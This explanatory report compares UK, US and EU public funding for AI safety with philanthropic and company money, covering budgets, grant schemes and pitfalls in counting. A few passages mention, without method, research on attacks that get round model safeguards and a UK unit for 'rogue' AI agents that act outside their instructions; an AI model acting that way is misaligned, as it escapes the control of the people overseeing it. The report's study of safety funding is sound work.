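# Government funding for AI safety: the UK and US institutes and EU programmes compared with private money

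## The public bodies, the private funders and the rules for counting their money

Government funding for AI safety is public money for research and testing meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Philanthropists and AI companies were already paying for this work in 2023, when the UK set up what it called the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The United States and the European Union followed within months.

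The three public bodies that matter most for a comparison with private money are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. They mainly test or supervise AI systems rather than give money away, and the money they spend on their own testers does not reach university laboratories or charities.

### What the three bodies do

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and turned into a permanent AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justified the move on the grounds that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of those evaluations happened inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need sensitive knowledge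 that only a government holds. The institute was to evaluate systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, researchers and governments. It is not a regulator and has no say over whether a company releases a model. It took its present name in February 2025. In July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, it moved to the Cabinet Office as ministers broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed it. The institute's work also includes grants, which DSIT (2025) offered to researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, with priority for projects that would not happen otherwise.

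CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Trump administration renamed and redirected it in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its functions as signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. The list does not include making grants. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier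 AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to act on the results. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same role under the new title. Most writing about its budget still calls it CAISI.

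The EU AI Office is a supervisor. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it within the European Commission's digital policy department, with effect from 21 February 2024, so that preparations for the EU's AI Act could start before the Act became law. The Office develops methods for evaluating general-purpose models, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches of the rules. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe. The decision gave it no fund of its own. It was staffed largely by redeployment, and its operating money comes from the AI objective of the Digital Europe Programme, a much wider spending programme. The Office contracts for technical help, while most EU research grants come from separate programmes.

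Private money comes from philanthropic funders and AI companies. Philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, make grants to charities, universities and individual researchers. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend mainly on their own safety staff and computing, though they also hire outside evaluators and give away computing credits and access to models. Relying on so few funders is risky because if one changes its mind, a large part of the field can be left without money.

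### Four choices in counting

Published comparisons differ on how much more funding AISI has than CAISI. In July 2026, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. If both comparisons used $10 million for CAISI, AISI's budget was a little under $60 million in the first and about $80 million in the second. A different budget year, a different exchange rate or a switch from money spent to money allocated could each explain the gap, but readers can't tell which.

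The definition of safety probably affects the totals more than any other choice. A narrow count includes only work on the safety of advanced AI systems, such as testing new models for dangerous capabilities or research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend). A broad count also includes trustworthy AI, robustness, standards and AI security in general. The narrow count is a better match for philanthropic money given for AI safety, which is mostly aimed at advanced systems, but governments don't budget that way. In 2023, the UK government defined AI safety as the understanding and prevention of nearly every type of harm from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. A narrow count therefore requires judging each programme individually, and careful people will disagree about borderline cases.

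Name changes make the counting harder. The count includes the UK's AI Security Institute, although it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The institute still gives its mission as understanding the risks of advanced AI and testing ways to reduce them, and it has since launched a fund for alignment research. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the new name as a turn towards cybersecurity and crime, which would exclude much of the institute's budget from a narrow count.

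Some money belongs in neither the narrow count nor the broad one. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab in the same package as new money for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which is biosecurity work and does not directly make AI systems safer. The sensible rule is to give the narrow count first and the broad one beside it, especially for EU programmes, whose budgets often can't be broken down further.

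Spending is either in-house (a body's own staff, computing and testing) or outside funding (grants and contracts to people it does not employ). There is a good case for counting both. A government tester who finds a way round a model's safeguards has added to safety whoever pays the salary, and leaving out in-house work would exclude nearly all the spending by AISI, CAISI and the AI companies. But only outside funding can replace a philanthropist's grant, because an independent research group that loses its main donor gets no help from a larger testing team in London. The two therefore need separate columns, so that their sum can show the size of the public effort and outside funding alone can be used to assess dependence on private donors.

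Funders can be compared only on annual figures, but these vary sharply from year to year because a body may award three years of grants in one month and nothing for the rest of the year. Multi-year totals smooth out this variation, and sometimes they are all a government publishes. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for AISI, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as a single sum within £2 billion for a wider AI plan, with no breakdown by year. Such a total can be divided by the number of years, as long as the result is labelled an average. A year such as "2026" also needs defining, because the financial year starts in April in Britain, October in the US and January in the EU.

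The last choice is whether to count in-kind support along with cash. The total should include only cash, with in-kind support listed next to it, because in-kind support is hard to value. There is a case for counting it, since safety research uses a great deal of computing and a laboratory with free access to a supercomputer has more resources than its cash alone. But AISI's description of itself, as reproduced by the grants database GrantForward, lists £100 million of initial funding next to priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing. The larger figure is the value of national machines that AISI shares with other researchers, not a budget, and it doesn't show how many hours the institute used. Companies' gifts of computing credits are also hard to value, because the giver values them at list price and may pay much less to supply them.

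### From announcement to outturn

A public funding figure also changes as it moves through government. In the UK, a minister usually announces it first. The government announced the extra £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 package four days before the budget it belonged to. The Treasury allocates money to departments in a Spending Review covering several years, Parliament approves spending a year at a time, and each department divides its share among its units. The units then make awards by signing grants and contracts. Outturn, the amount the government actually spent, appears in the accounts after the year ends.

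Later accounts of a funding announcement can omit its conditions. In 2023 the UK government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed that much. The £240 million was part of DSIT's settlement, but AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so anyone checking what was actually spent will have to look in both departments' accounts.

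In the United States the president makes a budget request, and Congress then works through two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a level of spending, and an appropriation provides the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient, offered an amendment for $100 million a year and then withdrew it. The bill would authorise $120 million in total, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million, so CAISI may receive less than that.

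Appropriation bills are also easy to misread. They give a total for each account and then set minimum or maximum amounts for parts of it. In a draft for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed $590 million for the trade agency in the Commerce Department, of which at least $16.4 million was for enforcing duties on Chinese goods and $102 million would stay available for a further year. Money appropriated for one year may therefore be spent in the next. The figures in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* are recommendations, and both chambers still have to agree on a law. Congress can take money back after appropriating it. It gave the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal computer upgrades, $50 million in fiscal 2023 and rescinded $100 million of earlier funding a year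 later, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. After an appropriation, the agency commits (or "obligates") the money by signing grants and contracts, and the payments, called outlays, may come years later.

The EU's seven-year budget sets a ceiling for each large programme. The Commission then adopts work programmes, usually for a year or two, which set an indicative sum for each call for proposals or tender. Money is awarded when the grant agreement or contract is signed. EU accounts record commitments, the sums the EU has legally promised, separately from payments, the sums it has paid out. A four-year project can therefore appear in full under commitments in its first year, before most of the money is paid.

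In an invented example, a government announces a £40 million fund for alignment research over four years. Of that, £28 million is the government's own cash, £8 million comes from a charity and £4 million is computing credits from a company. The government budgets its cash evenly over the four years. In the first year, the institute in charge signs three-year grants worth £5 million from the government's share and pays out £2 million.

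| Status | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | £40 million | All funders, cash and credits, four years |
| Budgeted | £7 million | Government cash for the first year |
| Awarded | £5 million | Grants signed in the first year from government cash |
| Spent | £2 million | Payments from government cash in the first year |

All four numbers are correct, and the first is twenty times the last. The £5 million is normally the right one to compare with a charity's grants in the same year, because charities tend to publish what they have awarded rather than what they have paid out. Every figure therefore needs its year, currency and status.

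### Common errors

Four mistakes account for much of the confusion, and real examples of the first three are easy to find.

- Reading a multi-year total as annual. Mint credited AISI with the £240 million it got in 2025 "and an annual budget of about £66 million", then set both beside CAISI's $10 million a year. A hurried reader could take £240 million for one year's money, or add the two British figures together, although the larger one covers several years of the same budget.

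- Reading an agency's whole AI budget as its safety institute's. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The centres, according to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026), are for manufacturing and for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. NIST itself presents them as an addition to its AI portfolio, separate from CAISI. Counting them as CAISI's would triple the centre's apparent budget for fiscal 2026.

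- Crediting a pooled fund to one government. The headline of Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* gives the Alignment Project to AISI alone. The article beneath it names other backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Amazon Web Services. Only AISI's own contribution is AISI's money.

- Counting one grant at both giver and receiver. If a foundation pays £1 million into a government's pooled fund, and the fund awards it to a university, the same £1 million can appear in the foundation's grants, the fund's awards and the university's research income. Adding up those three reports gives £3 million. The remedy is to count money once, at the funder that first gave it, and to use the later records only to see where it went.

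## What the UK AI Security Institute has to spend

AISI's published budget is £60 million for the financial year 2026/27, down from an initial £66 million the year before. Both figures come from an official table. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, but didn't say which years the money covers. If it runs to the end of the decade, AISI's yearly budget would rise to an estimated £90–100 million.

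### The first £100 million

The government's first commitment, in 2023, was £100 million for the Taskforce that became AISI. That would average £50 million a year if it were spread evenly over the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25, but the official record of what the institute spent is confusing.

DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which asked Parliament to revise the department's budget late in the year, compares each research body's budget with its 2024–25 spending and lists AISI's spending that year as zero. The institute dates from November 2023, though, and in 2024 ministers put it in charge of a grant programme worth up to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. DSIT explains the zero by saying that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", but it also described the £66 million for 2025/26 as "continued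 investment". Most likely AISI got its own line in the research budget in April 2025, and DSIT had recorded its earlier spending under another heading. A time series that includes the zero would wrongly show AISI going from nothing to £69 million in a year.

In 2023 the government conditionally promised to keep AISI's funding at its 2024–25 level. DSIT's comparison shows zero AISI spending for that year, so readers can't use it to check whether £60 million a year keeps the promise.

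Two other sums from the same period are easy to confuse with AISI's money. The AI Safety Summit of November 2023, a diplomatic event, cost the department £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The response does not mention whether any of this came out of the £100 million. In March 2024 ministers doubled their investment in the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for data science and AI, to a total of £100 million, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. This sum is separate from AISI's £100 million.

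### The cut inside the £240 million

The June 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, which looked like an increase. Civil Service World reported the sum under a headline about a £1.2 billion boost for DSIT, and the law firm Pinsent Masons listed it among the Chancellor's pledges.

On 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research plans to the end of the decade, with £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. That is a cash cut of about 9%, or £24 million over the four years. In a footnote, DSIT describes the money as being "to maintain current operations".

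The cut is larger when measured against the final budget for 2025/26. DSIT raised AISI's budget late in that year by £3 million to £69 million, so the fall to £60 million is about 13%. Inflation makes the cut larger still. Assuming prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy as much as about £55 million did in 2025/26, which is about 16% less than the original £66 million.

DSIT's overall research budget grows in real terms over the period, but AISI's line is one of only two, out of nine in the budget table, that are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The other is the UK's contribution to EU programmes, which DSIT expects to fall partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. The line for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency that funds high-risk research, more than doubles from £184 million to £400 million.

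DSIT called the figures a guide, and said that it would move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend or fail to deliver, and put more into those that do well. The extra £3 million in 2025/26 shows that AISI's budget could rise during a year, but DSIT could also have cut it. DSIT plans only to maintain current operations, not to expand the institute.

### The £120 million of October 2026

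By contrast, the next budget decision, announced on 24 October 2026, was an "additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing new systems, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the source of that wording, gives no period for the sum. It does give one for some smaller items, such as the £23 million "over the next three years" for the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effect of AI on jobs and growth. Accounts published after the Budget speech also give no period for the £120 million, including Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) and *Budget Bytes* (Kir, 2026), a breakdown by the technology trade body techUK.

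HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* set budgets for day-to-day spending up to 2028/29 and for capital up to 2029/30. DSIT's research spending counts as capital, which is why AISI's budget runs to 2029/30. If the £120 million is also research money, it could cover the three full years from 2027/28, at £40 million a year, or four years including the current one, at £30 million a year. Both schedules are assumptions.

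| Financial year | Published budget | With £120m over three years (assumed) | With £120m over four years (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m, later £69m | – | – |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £60m | £90m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £100m | £90m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £100m | £90m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £100m | £90m |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £360m | £360m |

A three-year spread seems more plausible than a four-year one. It matches the period given for the AI Economics Institute, and a four-year spread would require AISI to spend an extra £30 million in the five months between the Budget and the end of the financial year, when its budget for the whole year was £60 million. Neither argument is conclusive, and the government could also put most of the money into the first year or two, when the pressure to act is greatest. The Straits Times reported that two days before the announcement, governments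 and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

The four-year total is safer to quote than either yearly figure. If all the new money arrives by March 2030 and comes on top of the £240 million, AISI will have £360 million over the four years, 50% more than DSIT had planned. Its yearly budget would rise from £69 million in 2025/26 to either £90 million, an increase of about 30%, or £100 million, an increase of about 45%.

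Comparisons published since the Budget may omit the new money. The Associated Press' figure for CAISI in November 2026 implied about $80 million a year for AISI. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that is almost exactly £60 million, so the comparison probably used the old budget line.

The £120 million was also part of a larger package. Kir counts at least £415 million for "AI security initiatives", with under 30% going to AISI. The biggest item is £165 million for biosecurity: £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments. The lab's budget and the credits AI companies have promised it are separate from AISI's money. Adding the lab to the institute would give £220 million and overstate the new money for AI safety by more than 80%. Another £130 million goes to two cyber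 defence projects that will use AI to find weaknesses and protect networks. These may well reduce the damage attackers can do with AI, but they don't make AI systems themselves safer.

The £40 million that Professional Security reports for a National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. The unit will "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", meaning cases in which AI agents act outside their instructions. Loss of control over advanced systems is central to the narrow count, but responding to incidents is closer to policing than to research or testing, so the unit fits better in the broad count until the government explains what it will do. If its investigators study why agents escape their limits and publish their findings, there will be a good case for moving it to the narrow count.

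The package also includes more money for a scheme through which the government buys research from British companies. HM Treasury put the increase at £60 million and Kir at £80 million. Some of the money is for AI security and assurance and some is for health and care, but there is no breakdown, so neither count can include a figure for it.

### Staff, computing and what AISI actually spent

The figures above are budgeted or announced amounts. Actual spending is reported in the department's annual accounts for the year to the end of March 2026, published on 14 July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Their table of spending by main area has lines for bodies such as the Met Office and the Geospatial Commission, but none for AISI.

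DSIT spent about 99% of its capital budget in 2025–26. Its commentary on the shortfall mentions a £21.3 million underspend in the department's AI group, which it attributes to a supercomputer project, but does not mention AISI. This is mild evidence that AISI spent close to its £69 million budget, but DSIT's capital budget was more than £14 billion, so a gap of a few million pounds at one institute could easily have gone without comment. The £69 million should therefore still be labelled "budgeted". A freedom of information request revealed the exact cost of the 2023 summit, and another might reveal how much AISI actually spent.

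According to its annual report, AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. If each technical employee costs £200,000 a year with pension and overheads, which is a guess and probably a generous one, 100 would cost £20 million, less than a third of the £69 million budget. Even 150 would cost £30 million. So most of the budget probably goes on other staff, computing, outside contractors and grants. The single budget line does not show how AISI divides its money between in-house work and outside funding.

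AISI probably has more computing power than its budget suggests, because it shares national supercomputers with other researchers. One of them, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. If other budgets cover the cost of building and running these machines, AISI can do more testing than £69 million would buy on the open market. An American or European body that had to rent all its computing would need a larger budget to do the same work.

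AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 will make its spending in 2026/27 harder to trace. The government moved its cyber security directorate the other way, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, in June 2025, but the budget followed only with the revised estimates near the end of the financial year. DSIT then restated its figures for earlier years to include the directorate. If the Treasury handles AISI the same way, the institute's £60 million for 2026/27 will start the year in DSIT's budget and finish it in the Cabinet Office's. Someone adding up the two departments' documents could count the money twice, and someone checking only DSIT's final accounts could conclude that the government had stopped funding the institute.

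### Safeguarded AI and UKRI's money for AI

British public money also reaches AI safety through ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme funds research into mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. This is AI safety research, so it belongs in the narrow count. Because ARIA funds research done elsewhere, the programme is also closer to a philanthropist's grants than AISI's testing is.

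But DSIT's plans show ARIA as a single line, with £220 million in 2026/27 and £1.22 billion over the four years to 2029/30. Safeguarded AI is one of many programmes in that line, and crediting it with the whole amount would make ARIA look like a much larger safety funder than AISI. ARIA's research budget for 2025–26 was £183.7 million, which according to DSIT was £152.7 million more than the agency spent in 2024–25. ARIA therefore spent £31 million on all its work in 2024–25, and Safeguarded AI presumably accounted for a good deal less than that. This upper limit should be treated with some caution, because it comes from the same comparison that shows zero for AISI. For later years, ARIA's total is too large to provide a useful limit. At an invented share of 5%, Safeguarded AI would get £11 million in 2026/27, a significant addition to AISI's £60 million, but the real figure can only come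 from ARIA's own records of awards.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, which it says is its biggest single investment area for the period. That averages £400 million a year, more than six times AISI's planned budget. But the money is for AI research in general, and UKRI's summary of its strategy gives no figure for safety. The areas it names include explainable AI (systems whose reasoning people can follow), human-in-the-loop systems (in which a person keeps some control over decisions), AI agents, edge computing (running AI on local devices instead of in distant data centres) and sustainable AI. Some work on the first three would qualify for the broad count, and a little might qualify for the narrow one. Edge computing would normally qualify for neither.

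The safety money is also hard to separate from the rest of UKRI's general budget. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides the funds into "R&D buckets" such as curiosity-driven research, and a safety project could fall into more than one of them, so someone would have to classify the individual grants.

If 1% of UKRI's £1.6 billion went to safety, that would be £4 million a year, and 5% would be £20 million a year, a third of AISI's planned budget. These percentages are invented, but even a small share would matter, so it would be wrong to count UKRI's contribution as zero or to add the whole £1.6 billion to a total for AI safety.

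Some of the £1.6 billion could also be counted twice. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the sum includes work that UKRI will carry out on DSIT's behalf, and it may change as plans are settled. A grant scheme that another public body funds and UKRI administers could therefore appear in both bodies' totals. Until UKRI publishes a safety figure, the £1.6 billion should stay outside both counts, with a note that an unknown part of it belongs in them.

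## How much of the UK institute's money reaches outside researchers

AISI probably committed between £14 million and £19 million to grants for outside researchers in 2025/26, or 20–28% of its £69 million budget. The average share over three years is closer to a tenth. Both figures are estimates because AISI's largest grant scheme pools money from multiple funders, and AISI's announcement of the scheme did not give its own contribution.

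AISI has run three grant schemes since 2024: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. It also pays outside testers and suppliers under contract, so its total outside funding is somewhat higher than the grants alone.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

In May 2024 the UK government invited proposals on the risks that arise as AI spreads through systems society depends on, such as hospitals, banks and energy grids. According to its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), applicants had to be in the UK and have a host organisation, which could be a university, business, civil society group or part of government. Their teams could include people abroad.

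More than 300 applied and 20 succeeded, a success rate of under 7%. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

Each grant was worth up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million ministers had offered in 2024. AISI called these 12-month awards seed grants and planned larger ones in later rounds, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge. By the middle of 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the scheme as closed, with 20 projects under way and no date for another round, so the other £4.5 million counts as announced but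 not awarded.

Much of this money belongs only in the broad count. The 20 projects include work on AI risk training for union workers, the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearables, and the use of AI in judicial decisions. A few fit the narrow count better, such as an Oxford project on the safety of AI agents that operate a computer and a King's College London project on whether AI agents cooperate with each other.

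### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. It funds research closer to AISI's own, on the misuse of AI, attacks that get round a model's safeguards, and human oversight of autonomous systems. Universities and non-profits in any country can apply for £50,000 to £200,000.

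Applicants first send a short expression of interest, which AISI aims to assess within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks improving the proposal with a member of AISI's staff, called a research sponsor, and AISI decides within four weeks of receiving the full application. It then pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. A university can easily cover a month's salaries before it is paid, but a small non-profit with no reserves may struggle. In exceptional cases, AISI will consider making one payment in advance.

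At those grant sizes, £5 million would pay for between 25 and 100 projects. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) encouraged rejected Challenge Fund applicants to try the newer fund, so AISI had turned some down by the summer of 2025. AISI's pages on the Challenge Fund don't give the number of awards, so the £5 million is also best treated as money announced rather than money awarded.

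### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *Our priority research areas* says the project addresses how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do. Both problems are central to the narrow count.

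Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and the funders would consider larger requests. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation, so most PhD students could not lead a project. AISI said it would usually find hosts for independent researchers.

Companies faced different rules. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a business that had already received more than £315,000 in such grants over three financial years could be ineligible for another. The project could instead offer companies venture capital, which isn't a grant because the investor receives a stake in the business and may get the money back with a profit. AISI has not said whether the fund's published total includes any venture capital.

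According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, expressions of interest for the first round were due by 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to work with a research sponsor before submitting a full application by 15 October. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. Proposals had to pass tests of relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

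The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. If AISI kept to its timetable, its staff read more than 100 applications a day during the week of the first sift. That sift was probably much quicker than the one for the Systemic grants, where outside reviewers outnumbered the final winners by more than seven to one.

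By the time the government announced the results in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The 60 projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average is £450,000 per project, but the average in cash may be lower because Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had promised up to £5 million in computing credits. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the average is about £370,000 in cash.

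The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable. Another is LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system to judge hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Few of these researchers would have qualified for the Systemic grants, which were open only to applicants in the UK.

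AISI recommended that the projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project as a whole. It didn't explain the difference, but a four-month project starting in early December would finish just as the British financial year ends. Applicants at AISI's webinar pointed out that the schedule left little time to hire anyone. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their plans, and that it would accommodate a later start where possible. Even so, a six-month government grant can't replace a philanthropist's funding for two years of a postdoctoral researcher's time.

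The second round did not open in summer 2026 as planned. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government had both promised it in February, and in March AISI's website still said it was expected. By mid-August, AISI had changed its *The Alignment Project* page to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes, for which it gave no terms or dates.

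AISI gave no reason, but lack of money is a plausible one. In February it had described the £27 million as available for research. By August it said it had awarded over £27 million in the first round, which would leave little or nothing for a second. AISI's own budget had meanwhile fallen to £60 million. The £120 million that the government promised in October 2026 covers research as well as testing, so some of it could pay for another round, but ministers have not said that it will.

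### Who paid the £27 million

The £27 million comes from multiple funders, and AISI does not control it as a single fund. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria and sign its own grant agreements with researchers, and some of the money may never pass through AISI's accounts.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same abbreviation as the American centre), for example, pledged C$1 million at the launch. The money went to Canadian researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that runs the institute's research programme, although the headline of BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* suggests a payment to Britain. Four projects will each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That comes to C$660,000, or C$1.32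 million if all four are extended. At the exchange rate implied by BetaKit's figures, each project gets about £85,000 a year, far below the average award.

OpenAI's contribution is the largest that any funder has published. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit also on the list of funders, helps to administer the grant, so its records may include the same money.

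Most of the other funders' contributions have no published value. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would provide computing but did not give its value. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and three other private funders joined, and the total rose by £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, so the other new partners can have given no more than about £6.4 million between them.

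| Funder | Published contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m ($7.5m) | Grant |
| AWS | Up to £5m | Computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$1m (about £0.5m) | Grants through CIFAR |
| Anthropic | No figure | Computing, at least in part |
| Microsoft, Australian AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | No separate figures; about £6.4m together at most | Not stated |
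| AISI, UKRI, ARIA | No figures | Not stated |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | No figures | Not stated |

The published sums show only that the public share is between 2% and 79%. The minimum counts just Canada's £0.5 million, the only public contribution with a published figure. The maximum assumes that governments provided everything except OpenAI's contribution, and it falls to 61% if the total includes £5 million of AWS credits.

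Narrowing the range requires some guesswork. Subtracting the contributions of OpenAI and Canada and the full AWS credits leaves about £16 million from 12 other funders. AISI leads the project and probably gave more than any of the others, so £5–10 million is a reasonable guess for its share. If UKRI, ARIA and the Australian institute together gave another £2–4 million, the public share is between about a quarter and just over half.

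| Case | Public money | Share of £27m |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: Canada only | £0.5m | 2% |
| Low estimate: AISI £5m, other public bodies £2.5m | £7.5m | 28% |
| High estimate: AISI £10m, other public bodies £4.5m | £14.5m | 54% |
| Maximum, if the total includes £5m of AWS credits | £16.4m | 61% |
| Maximum, if it includes no AWS credits | £21.4m | 79% |

Counting the Alignment Project as £27 million of government funding therefore probably overstates the public money by a factor of two to four. A comparison with private funders would be even less accurate, because it would count OpenAI's £5.6 million as public money instead of private.

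### The grants as a share of AISI's budget

AISI's own grants come to an estimated £14–19 million: up to £4 million for the Systemic grants, £5 million for the Challenge Fund and an assumed £5–10 million for the Alignment Project. Counting all of this in 2025/26 could overstate that year's total, because AISI may have signed some of the Systemic grants before the financial year began and may not have awarded the whole Challenge Fund.

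Even if AISI had paid for all of the Alignment Project that OpenAI and Canada did not fund, its grants would total about £30 million, or 43% of its £69 million budget. Most of AISI's money therefore goes to its own staff and computing, or to contractors.

A single year's share is also a poor guide to what outside researchers can expect, because AISI made most of its awards close together. If AISI had £50 million in 2024/25, half of the government's original £100 million, its budget for the three years to March 2027 would be £179 million, and £14–19 million in grants would be 8–11% of that. This average assumes that AISI makes no other large awards before March 2027, and whether that holds now depends on the academic programmes it says it expects to run.

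### The case for and against pooling

Pooling allowed AISI to offer much larger grants than before. The top award in the Alignment Project is £1 million, five times the limit in either of the earlier schemes. Pooling also made the fund large relative to others in the field. The Alignment Project had $20 million at its launch, while Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in this area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

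But a government can reach that scale without partners. ARIA had already announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, more than twice the Alignment Project's total after the new partners joined. (This must be a multi-year sum, since it is more than ARIA spent on all its work in 2024–25.)

A better argument for pooling is that funders can share the cost of choosing projects. AISI had already found and assessed 101 promising proposals when the extra £12 million arrived. At an average of £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the new money paid for about 27 more from the same applications. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its grant. A company or small foundation funding the same researchers alone would have had to run its own competition, and might not have had the staff to judge proposals in fields from complexity theory to cognitive science.

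Pooling also helps money cross borders, or at least helps governments coordinate when it doesn't. Canada could support its own researchers and still give them access to AISI's experts and the project's computing. This arrangement avoids paying foreign universities, which governments often find politically difficult.

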